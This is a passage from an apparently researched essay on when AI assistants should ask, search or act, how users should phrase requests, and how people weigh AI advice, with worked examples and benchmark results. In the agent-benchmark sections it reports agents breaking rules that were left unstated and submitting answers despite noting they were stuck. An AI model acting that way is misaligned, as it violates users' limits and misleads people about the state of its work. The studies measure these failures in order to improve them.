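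Suppose first that the assistant picks each option at random from its beliefs about what a person wants. If explaining and reading the options both take moderate effort, she should describe part of what she wants and let the list cover the rest. Three yes-or-no features that she leaves open produce eight combinations, so the list has to grow quickly with the number of open features. If explaining takes a great deal of effort, she should say nothing and browse. If it takes little enough effort, the assistant should return only one result. Dong and colleagues give the example of a long research report, where reading two versions would be a burden, so it makes sense to put the effort into the request.

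The answer changes if the assistant can move its options closer to what she said. When there are many features, she should then use only the cheaper method, explaining or choosing. The reason is that the best achievable match depends only on the total information, T, from both sources:

Match = √(1 − e^(−2T/d))

A nat of information therefore counts the same whether it comes from her message or her choice. With 15 features, a match of 0.8 takes roughly 11 bits. She could send all 11 and receive one option, or send nothing and choose from about 2,100. This also suggests that part of the case for mixing the two methods comes from the assistant picking options at random, which wastes some of what she told it.

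The model's weak point is its formula for the effort of choosing, in which going from 1,000 options to 2,000 adds no more effort than going from one to two. That is reasonable if she can filter the list or rule out half of it at a glance, but not if she has to read every description. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the results would scale differently if the effort grew in proportion to the length of the list. They also give an example with 15 features in which the best list has 15 options, but their stated growth rate, an exponent of 0.15 per feature, implies about nine. The model is better evidence that lists and explanations can replace each other than it is of how long a list should be.

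### Using the population to decide what to ask

A traveller who has never been to Naples may not know which of her preferences matter there. The assistant may know that visitors who like one museum tend to like the others, so her answer about one helps it predict her opinion of the rest. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this situation. Each person belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes on n yes-or-no features, but departs from the group's taste on each feature with probability p. The assistant knows these probabilities. It asks about some features and fills in the others, and each question lowers the payoff by as much as one correct feature raises it.

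With ten features, groups of equal size and p = 10%, an assistant that asks nothing gets five features right on average. If it asks about one, it can guess each of the other nine with 82% accuracy, for a score of 7.38 after subtracting one point for the question. A second question lowers the score to 6.56.

If 90% of people belong to one group, the assistant gets its highest average score, 8.2, by asking nothing and assuming everyone is in the majority. But it gets nine features right for people in the majority and only one for those in the minority. The average does not show this difference, just as it does not show an off-centre default in Castro and colleagues' model. A person who knows her tastes are unusual should volunteer them, because an assistant that aims for the highest average may have no reason to ask.

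Park and colleagues also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with a lower cost of 0.3 per question. Asking four questions gave the highest average score. When the researchers put enough weight on the people who fared worst, asking about all ten kinds became best. In their theoretical model, where questions cost more, a very strong concern for the worst-off makes asking nothing best again. So concern for fairness does not by itself determine how many questions to ask.

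### Demonstrations, instructions, descriptions and codes

So far, a message has had a size but no form. The traveller can actually convey her preferences in several ways, which fail differently:

| Form | Example | Where it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | She books one trip herself while the assistant watches | Similar trips | The assistant copies an accident |
| Instruction | "Book the hotel beside the station" | This choice | The hotel is full |
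| Description | "A lift matters more than the price" | Any hotel | The assistant weighs other features wrongly |
| Exact code | A score from 0 to 1,023 for every hotel | Any hotel with a score | The assistant misreads the scale |

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied when an instruction is better than a description. They define the *horizon*, H, as the number of choices the assistant will make after hearing the message. The speaker can see the first choice but not the later ones. The value of a message per choice is

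(1/H) × value for the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average value for future choices

Suppose that naming a hotel is worth 10 euros on this trip and nothing later, while describing what matters in a hotel is worth 7 euros now and 4 on each later trip. Naming the hotel is better if there is only one trip. Over two trips, the description is worth 11 euros in total, 1 more than naming the hotel, and its advantage grows by 4 euros with each further trip.

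To see whether people act on this, Sumers and colleagues asked 99 participants to advise tourists who were picking mushrooms. Each participant advised 28 tourists, choosing either an instruction to pick a certain mushroom or a description of how good or bad a certain colour or other feature was. Most chose an instruction when the tourist would visit only the patch the participant could see, but they favoured descriptions when the tourist would go on to one or three unseen patches. All but three participants used both kinds of advice.

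The researchers also used these messages to compare simulated listeners. One that took the messages literally earned an average of 0.79 in future patches. One that also considered why the speaker had chosen that message, and how far ahead the speaker was thinking, earned 0.94. Most of the improvement came from instructions, which give a literal listener little information about other cases. However, the participants chose from short menus, and both sides knew exactly what every message meant. A person who tells an assistant that "a lift matters" can't be sure it will understand exactly what they mean.

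An exact code depends even more on a shared understanding. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a person who moves around a maze so that a robot can learn which squares are good. She could head for the squares she likes, or she could ignore the maze and use left and right as binary digits to spell out the value of every square. Ten moves are enough to give a square any score from 0 to 1,023. But if the robot swaps the meanings of left and right, it will read the highest score, 1,023, as the lowest, 0.

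A demonstration carries less information than a code, but its failures are less severe. It requires only that people act roughly according to their preferences, and they tend to make smaller mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell argued that this can limit how badly the robot does, whereas there is no such limit when a code is misread. The argument is persuasive for codes without redundancy, but a traveller can protect a code by adding an example, such as "1,023 is the best, like the place in Lisbon".

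Even a demonstration can mislead an assistant that reads too much into it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a person who walks along a path beside some grass. If she is just going somewhere, she may take the path even though walking on the grass is fine. Someone teaching a robot where it may go would cross the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that wrongly believes it is being taught will therefore conclude, when she keeps to the path, that the grass is off limits.

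Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a common payoff, this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one, taking a teacher's actions at face value. The proof compares three pairs:

- A teacher with a robot that takes her at face value does at least as well as an ordinary person with the same robot, because the teacher has adapted to it.
- An ordinary person with that robot does at least as well as an ordinary person with a robot that expects a lesson, because taking her at face value is the best response to her.

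They then tested the idea on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with safe and dangerous colours. The robot's inferences were least accurate when it assumed people were teaching and they were not. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot did slightly better by taking their actions at face value, though the difference was not statistically significant. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

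This seems to conflict with the mushroom experiment, where reasoning about the speaker's intentions helped. The difference may be that the menus left little doubt about what a message could mean, while people can teach through their movements in many ways. An assistant should probably infer more from the words a person chooses than from the route they take.

### When users do not know the default or their own preferences

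Castro and colleagues assume that users know both what they want and what the assistant will do by default. Experienced users may come close to this, but a new user knows little about the assistant's defaults.

A user may know what she wants but not how common it is. In the earlier example, if her preference could lie anywhere in the population, she loses 1 on average by saying nothing. Her best policy is to send half a bit, which lowers the expected loss to 0.85. That is more than she needs to say if she is at 0.5, and too little if she is at 2. Saying too little can be much worse than saying too much. A user at 2 who assumes that the default will suit her loses 4 instead of 1.12, while a user at 0.5 who writes as precisely as someone at 2 loses 0.95 instead of 0.25.

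A person can look at a first draft before deciding how much to explain. Castro and colleagues simulated users who try the assistant and then do the work themselves if they dislike the result. The results still became more alike over repeated training rounds.

An assistant can teach users how it interprets their input. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, studied people who used a joystick to tell a robot arm which object they wanted. A notepad and a marker lay close together, so pointing straight at the notepad was ambiguous. The robot might read "up" as the notepad and "down" as the marker, but a new user would have to discover this by trial and error. The researchers made the robot exaggerate its movements in the direction the user should push, while still helping with the task. Users spent less time at the joystick than when they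 had to discover the convention or read instructions. A language-model assistant could teach its conventions in a similar way, by using the wording it can act on most easily when it restates a request for the user to check.

Users who do not yet know their own preferences present a harder problem. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a visitor from a society without tea or coffee. If the visitor picks tea on the first morning, a helpful machine should not conclude that it should always make tea from then on.

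*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) presents a formal model meant to capture "information asymmetry and the cost of equalizing it". A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs are initially unknown. In the assisted version, the person suggests an option each round, the assistant decides which option to take, and only the person sees the payoff. The asymmetry arises because the person keeps learning things that the assistant can only infer from her suggestions.

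Suppose the traveller has a usual hotel that is always worth 6. A new one is worth 8 on average, but her first stay there is worth only 2, so she goes back to suggesting the usual hotel. If the assistant assumes that she already knows what she likes, it will book the usual hotel every time, and she will never learn that the new one is better on average. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant that takes the person's most frequent suggestion can get stuck in this way.

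A better assistant would occasionally send her back to the new hotel. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can help her settle on the best option in the long run if she most often suggests the one with the best average so far. The assistant has to keep trying every option, though less and less often, and otherwise follow her most frequent suggestion.

They also found that a person who chooses badly alone can be easy to help. Suppose every stay is either good or bad, and the traveller suggests the same hotel after a good stay and a different one after a bad stay. On her own, she would keep leaving the best hotel after a single bad night. But the assistant can infer from each suggestion how the last stay went. It can then choose as well as if it had seen every result, often by not following the suggestion. This works only if the assistant knows the rule she is following. If she sometimes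 changes hotels for variety, the assistant will mistake a good stay for a bad one.

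## When the assistant should search, ask or act

An assistant that cannot tell whether the traveller disliked her last hotel or just wanted a change could ask her, search her old messages for clues, or book something and risk a mistake. To choose, it has to estimate how much an answer would improve its decision.

### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is the expected rise in payoff from deciding after an answer instead of before it. A question is worth asking if this value exceeds its cost:

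Net value = expected payoff of acting after the answer − expected payoff of the best action now − cost of asking

The first term averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, because the assistant has to decide whether to ask before it knows the answer.

Take the File Deletion Game, and suppose that the assistant can ask the person which version her computer runs, at a cost of c per question. If the code is legacy code, the best action now is to run it, which earns 1 on average. After an answer, the assistant would run the code on version 1.0 for 3 and drop it on version 2.0 for 0, which averages 1.5. The answer is therefore worth 0.5. If the code is modern, acting now earns 0 on average and acting after an answer earns 2.5, so the answer is worth 2.5. The best policy depends on the cost:

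| Cost of a question | Best policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Ask every time | 2 − c |
| Between 0.5 and 2.5 | Ask only if the code is modern | 1.75 − c/2 |
| Above 2.5 | Never ask | 0.5 |

The timing of the exchange also matters. In the original game, Garber and colleagues assume that deferring to the person has no cost, so the pair can earn 1.75. If she then announces her version at the start of every job, the average gain is 0.25, so the announcement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. If the assistant asks for the version only after it has found legacy code, the exchange happens half as often for the same average gain, so it is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.5.

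As in the Naples example, uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. The assistant is equally unsure which version the computer runs whether the code is legacy or modern, but the answer is worth five times as much when the code is modern. A rule such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" would treat the two cases alike. It can also stop an assistant from asking when it should. Suppose that the code is modern, the assistant is 95% sure that the computer runs version 2.0, and a crash would cost 100 instead of 5. Running the code would lose 0.25 on average and dropping it would earn nothing, but asking first would earn an average of 4.75, minus the cost of the question.

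### Acting, asking or doing less

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to office software. In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the software can take the next step. Microsoft's LookOut read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

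Horvitz gave each combination of action and goal a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the values are:

| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, opening it is worth 0.7 + 0.3p and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. Software that can't ask should therefore open the calendar when p is above 1/3. If it can ask, it can always do the right thing afterwards, but asking subtracts 0.1 from the value, leaving 0.9. Asking is then best when p is between 1/6 and 2/3.

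Several of Horvitz's twelve principles reduce the harm done by a wrong guess. Users should be able to dismiss the software easily, and it should wait for a moment when it will distract them less. It should do less when it is less certain. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. In the Naples example, the assistant could reserve a refundable room while the traveller is busy. A mistake would do little harm, so the answer to the assistant's question would be worth less.

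### Estimating the value with a language model

LookOut had to consider only whether the user wanted one particular service. A request to a language-model assistant can have many meanings, and nobody has written down their probabilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the model estimate them during the conversation. At each turn:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, which determines the best action now and its expected payoff.
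2. It considers a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and what it would believe after receiving it.
4. The algorithm averages the payoff of the best action over the answers, then subtracts the payoff of acting now and the cost of the question.
5. If the highest net value is positive, the assistant asks that question. Otherwise it acts.

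Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025 and well behind current models. In two versions of 20 Questions, the assistant had to identify one of 100 animals or diagnose one of 15 medical conditions, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. In the other tests, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, or buy a product from a request that left out details. They compared their rule with alternatives that included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They report that their rule, without any tuning, matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions.

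With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value rule scored 14.14 on the combined animal and medical task, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. The scores work out as the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis. But the penalty was so small that always asking the maximum, 20 questions about an animal and ten about a patient, scored 14.40. At 0.05 per question, the value rule scored 9.07, the best fixed number of questions, ten, scored 8.30, and always asking the maximum scored 6.00.

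The value rule can do better than a confidence threshold because it takes the stakes into account. In one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident after nine questions that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome, so a 90% threshold would have ended the questioning with the wrong answer. Using the value rule, the model continued and reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, after 13 questions. In an animal game, the model using the value rule stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca at 55% confidence, while the threshold rule would have required 17 questions.

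The algorithm looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too early. Suppose the traveller and her sister are each free on either Friday or Saturday, with even odds, and the assistant must book them either one table together or two separate ones. The right booking is worth 10 euros, the wrong one nothing, and each question costs 1 euro. A guess is worth 5 euros on average. Learning when only one of them is free doesn't change the odds that their evenings match, so either question alone would lose 1 euro, and the algorithm asks neither. Asking both would yield 10 − 2 = 8 euros.

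An assistant could avoid this by planning whole sequences of questions, but Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) note in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* that such planning is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is very unlikely. They also look only one step ahead, in a cooperative version of Battleship. A captain who sees part of an 8-by-8 board can fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who sees the whole board. Among 42 human players, pairs who asked more questions tended to aim better.

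The human partners answered correctly 92.5% of the time, so even the best yes-or-no question yielded only about 0.62 bits of information instead of one. Some language models also asked questions whose answers could not have given them any new information. These made up 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's.

Grand and colleagues let the language model propose questions, while a program tested each one against a sample of the Battleship boards that were still possible. The program chose the most informative question and the square most likely to contain a ship. It asked the question only if the answer would improve the next shot enough to justify the delay. With this help, Llama 4 Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. Its win rate against GPT-5 rose from zero to 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. A weak model can evidently ask good questions if a program calculates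 how informative each one is. But a program can generate possible boards far more easily than it can generate everything a traveller might want.

### When several agents share one person

An assistant can often look for an answer before it asks. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person who supervises several agents, each with its own task and one missing detail. An agent can search existing records, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on the detail. People increasingly work this way. The paper cites usage evidence from OpenAI's coding agent Codex that people run several agents at once and step in when one needs clarification, and an internal Anthropic study in which employees built tools to triage competing requests from their agents.

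Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21. If that also fails, the third succeeds with probability 0.075/0.55, or about 0.14. The probability falls because each failure makes it less likely that the answer is in the records.

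An agent that has already asked a person and has no other work should keep searching while she is unavailable, as long as q(k) × (η + w/a) is greater than the cost of a search. Here η is the cost of her answer, w is the cost of one period of delay, and a is the chance that she is available in any period. If η and w are both 1, a is 0.5 and a search costs 0.1, the agent should stop after five failed searches.

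An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early. Take a simpler case in which one search settles whether the records contain the answer, with even odds. Notifying the person costs 1, and the other costs are as before. An agent that asks first searches only if the person turns out to be unavailable, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer. The expected total costs are:

| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
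|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search, because it would otherwise sit idle while the person answers. An agent with other work should ask, because it can keep working while it waits, whereas searching would delay that work. The more efficient policy relies more on the person, raising the chance that they have to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

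The person also has to decide whose question to answer first. It would be convenient to give each question a score and answer the highest, but Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task separately is always right. In their example, the person is always available and three agents have run out of other work:

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
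|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first because it is more urgent. The total cost is then 6.10, compared with 6.135 if she starts with B. When C joins the queue, she should start with B, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving her free to answer C. The total cost is then 7.36 instead of 7.65. A and B are the same in both cases, so scoring each one separately can't give the right order both times.

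Computing the best plan for many tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. They solve each task alone, then add the extra cost of sharing one person for each pair of tasks. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

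The researchers also tested the policy with purchasing agents that ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. It had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two others in one. Its advantage over a policy that ignored the other agents was 11.2% when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, but this average comes from only ten sets of tasks with very different results. The person was played by a script that always gave the right answer, and the agents made no mistakes.

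Agents in this model never act on a guess, so the model complements the value-of-information rule but doesn't replace it. A purchasing agent that could cancel orders for free would have less reason to search or ask before placing one.

### How agents behave when instructions are incomplete

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested language models on coding tasks with details missing. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, but when they interacted with the user, their results improved by up to 74%. In newer tests, too, users' answers help a great deal, and agents often fail to ask for them.

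Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs worth at least $4,000 each. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before it started to build. The share of tasks in which the software passed every test was:

| Model | No questions | After questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
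| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed between half and two thirds of the gap. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, reaching 67% after asking questions. The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so these figures show how much questions can help, but not how often agents ask on their own.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks with some of the information vague or missing. Each model ran in four different *harnesses*, which are the software that gives a model its tools and manages the information it receives. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks under three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% under the fourth. Asking rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so a developer may be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

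Agents were especially poor at noticing missing rules, since an agent can finish a task without knowing a rule but cannot get far without a goal. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as which data the agent could use, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke a rule in every finished run. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of the questions that agents did ask by substituting in the results the same agents got with complete instructions. They estimated that the questions would raise success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when a restriction was missing.

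In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks. With complete information, four models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. On software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The drop is steep partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. In a task with four gaps, an agent that noticed each gap 90% of the time would find all four only 66% of the time.

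The timing of an answer matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information at different points in an agent's work. On one set of short tasks, the share that agents solved in at least one of three attempts was:

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
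| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value early in the task, because nearly everything the agent does depends on it. Very late information about the inputs seems to have done more harm than good, though the samples were small. But on a set of code repairs, telling the agent about a missing constraint 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%.

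When left to decide whether and when to ask questions, the three models in this study, all older ones, asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent cannot ask everything at the start, because it has not yet discovered some of the gaps. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent should settle the goal before it begins and ask about other details as soon as it finds it needs them.

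### Training models to ask useful questions

Much of the training of language models rewards a good immediate reply, which can favour a confident guess over a question. CollabLLM (Wu et al., 2025) instead rewards a reply for its estimated effect on the rest of a simulated conversation, so a model can be rewarded for asking a question that leads to a better answer later.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding its questions directly. It gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

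However, these rewards do not reflect the value of information. Leaving aside the final reward, a question is worth asking whenever it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap, since 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. The threshold is the same whether the missing information is a trivial detail or could prevent a serious mistake. This matters little in a benchmark where any unaddressed gap causes failure, but in ordinary work it could lead an assistant to ask too much about small things. *Asking What Matters* (2026) takes a better approach for coding tasks by measuring how much different kinds of missing information affect success, then using the results to design the training objectives.

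An agent should also recognise when a request is already clear. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to decide whether to ask based on how valuable the answer would be. Tested on a mix of vague and clear instructions, the agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and made the right decision about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods that questioned a similar share of the vague instructions could be much less accurate, because they also asked about clear ones.

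### When the probabilities and costs are unknown

A real assistant knows neither the probabilities nor the cost of the person's time, but it often doesn't need precise values, because an error matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose that the assistant in the File Deletion Game has legacy code and a question costs 0.3. It should ask if the probability of version 1.0 is between 10% and 70%. If the true probability is 50%, an assistant that estimates 35% or 65% will still correctly ask, while one that estimates 75% will lose 0.2 on average by running the code without asking.

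Wang and colleagues tested how much such errors matter in their model. They gave their policy wrong figures for the person's availability, the chance that the records held the answer (halved in one test), and the chance that a search would find it. The average cost was at most 0.74% above the optimum, compared with 0.10% with the right figures, though the cost in the worst single case was 10.3% above.

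Language models' own estimates are a weaker basis for the calculation. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical conditions. The value rule still scored well when the penalty per question was low, but poorly when it was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should not score below 0 on average, because it allows a question only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model probably overestimated the gains. Choosing the question with the highest estimate makes this worse, since that estimate is often the most inflated. An assistant could compensate by requiring a margin, such as an estimated gain of at least twice the penalty.

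Better estimates help only if agents act on them. In one class of its failures on Trinh and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway 45% of the time.

The burden a question places on the person is easier to find out, because the person can state it. A traveller who writes "don't interrupt me before six unless it's about more than 50 euros" has given her assistant most of what it needs to decide when to ask. Possibilities missing from the assistant's prior are harder to deal with. If it has never considered that some data might be off limits, it assigns no value to asking whether it may use them. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what an agent may do and which data it may use, because agents rarely ask about either.

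## How much the assistant should tell the person

An assistant can write far more than the traveller has time to read. She also has to decide how much of what she reads to believe and combine it with what she already knows. Her attention and judgement limit what the assistant can usefully tell her, just as reviewers' attention limited the company whose developers doubled their output with AI.

She also can't easily tell when the assistant has something worth hearing. The assistant can notice that it lacks her travel dates and ask for them, but if her hotel's lift is broken, she has no particular reason to ask about it. The assistant therefore has to judge which findings to volunteer. If her time is worth 30 euros an hour, reading a ten-word warning about the lift takes about 2 cents' worth. Reading a 5,000-word account of the rejected itineraries takes more than 10 euros' worth and will seldom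 change her decision.

A true and relevant message can make the person's decision worse, because she doesn't always make the best use of what she reads. If she did, the only reason to leave anything out would be the time and effort of communicating it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain how this can happen. *Information overlap* is the share of one partner's information that the other already has. *Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, so that the person counts the shared evidence twice.

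Suppose the traveller is estimating the quality of a hotel and has read 25 reviews, each an equally noisy sign of the true quality. Without any reviews, her expected squared error would be 1, and her general knowledge of hotels is as informative as 25 reviews. Reading n different reviews reduces the error to 25/(25 + n), so her own 25 reduce it to 0.5.

The assistant now tells her the average rating in the m reviews it has read. She has already read k of them, but treats them all as new. In Amin and colleagues' model, her error becomes

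(25/N) × (1 + 2k/N), where N = 50 + m

The first factor is what the error would be if she had read none of the assistant's reviews, and the second is the penalty for the overlap. If she has read 60% of the assistant's reviews, the errors are:

| Reviews the assistant has read | She ignores its rating | She counts shared reviews twice | She allows for the overlap | She relies on the assistant alone | She hears only the new reviews |
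|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (3 shared) | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.833 | 0.481 |
| 25 (15 shared) | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 40 (24 shared) | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.379 |

If the person counts shared reviews twice, the assistant should withhold its rating when it has read fewer than 10 reviews, because the rating would make her estimate worse. When it has read between 10 and 30, she does better with the rating than either partner would alone. Above 30, she should leave the estimate to the assistant, because her own adjustments make it worse. A person who allowed for the overlap would never need to leave the estimate to the assistant.

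The pattern depends on what share of the assistant's reviews she has also read. When the assistant has read only a few reviews, each one she counts twice hurts her estimate about as much as a new one helps it, so using its rating always improves her estimate if she has read less than half of its reviews. In this example, if she has read more than 75% of them, combining its rating with her own estimate is never best. She should then decide alone while the assistant has read fewer reviews than she has, and rely on it once it has read more.

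It is better for the assistant to pass on only the reviews the person hasn't read than to say nothing. She then has nothing to count twice and less to read. This works even better than having her allow for the overlap in an overall average, because the average mixes old reviews with new ones and she cannot fully separate them. The assistant does need to know which reviews she has read. Amin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train AI systems to predict what people miss.

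An AI's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to its value as an adviser. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined the patient and suspects the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both suspect it based on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. An equally accurate AI that studied the same evidence as the doctor might add almost nothing.

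A more capable AI's information doesn't necessarily overlap less with its user's. Amin and colleagues show that the overlap stays about the same if the AI samples more widely from the same pool of evidence. An assistant that reads more of the same review site will keep finding reviews the traveller has seen, whereas access to the hotel's maintenance records could give it something new to tell her.

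The model contains no data on people, and it assumes that they know exactly how reliable each source is but completely ignore the overlap between sources. Experiments suggest that real people misjudge both.

### What people do with an AI's judgement

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's estimated probabilities of various conditions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

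The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, but seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's, and their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident but got worse when it was uncertain. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, they made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimates as independent of their own although both came partly from the same X-ray. Only the second mistake can make the advice harmful, because a radiologist who merely gave the AI too little weight would still gain from it.

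Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, later argued for a clear separation of roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). But the case for separation depends on mistakes that radiologists might learn to avoid. If they had correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own assessment, many more patients would have been better off with a radiologist who had the AI's help. The AI used a method from 2019, so the experiment is better evidence about people than about current systems.

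An experiment on fact-checking shows how much human time such a division of labour can save. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could not, but the researchers adjusted its stated probabilities to match how often it was right. They first measured how well 1,501 people did at each level of AI confidence, then used the results to design several policies and tested them on new participants, who were each responsible for 40 statements:

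| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People, with a rounded assessment (24%, 57% or 81% likely to be true) | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| The AI | 73.3% | none |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
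| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

Under the last policy, the AI counted as confident if it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. In these cases, people who saw the AI's assessment would have done better to copy it. The researchers found that people under-responded to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI. For example, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at even odds, but the researchers estimate that this reduced accuracy only slightly.

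People were right 62% of the time on statements to which the AI gave even odds, so they contributed something it lacked when it was unsure. Telling them about its uncertainty added almost nothing, and the 0.2-point difference between the last two policies is not statistically significant. If the goal is accuracy, the AI should decide the cases it is confident about and hand over the rest, with or without its opinion. If people must make every decision, the AI should tell them what it thinks, but one of three ratings, which carries at most 1.6 bits, is as useful as an exact percentage.

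However, giving people the uncertain cases without the AI's assessment took about 19 minutes of human time for each additional correct answer, compared with letting the AI decide everything. At 30 euros an hour, this is worthwhile only if each additional correct answer is worth at least about 9.50 euros. GPT-4o is also an old model, and an untrained person could probably improve on a current model with web access for far fewer statements.

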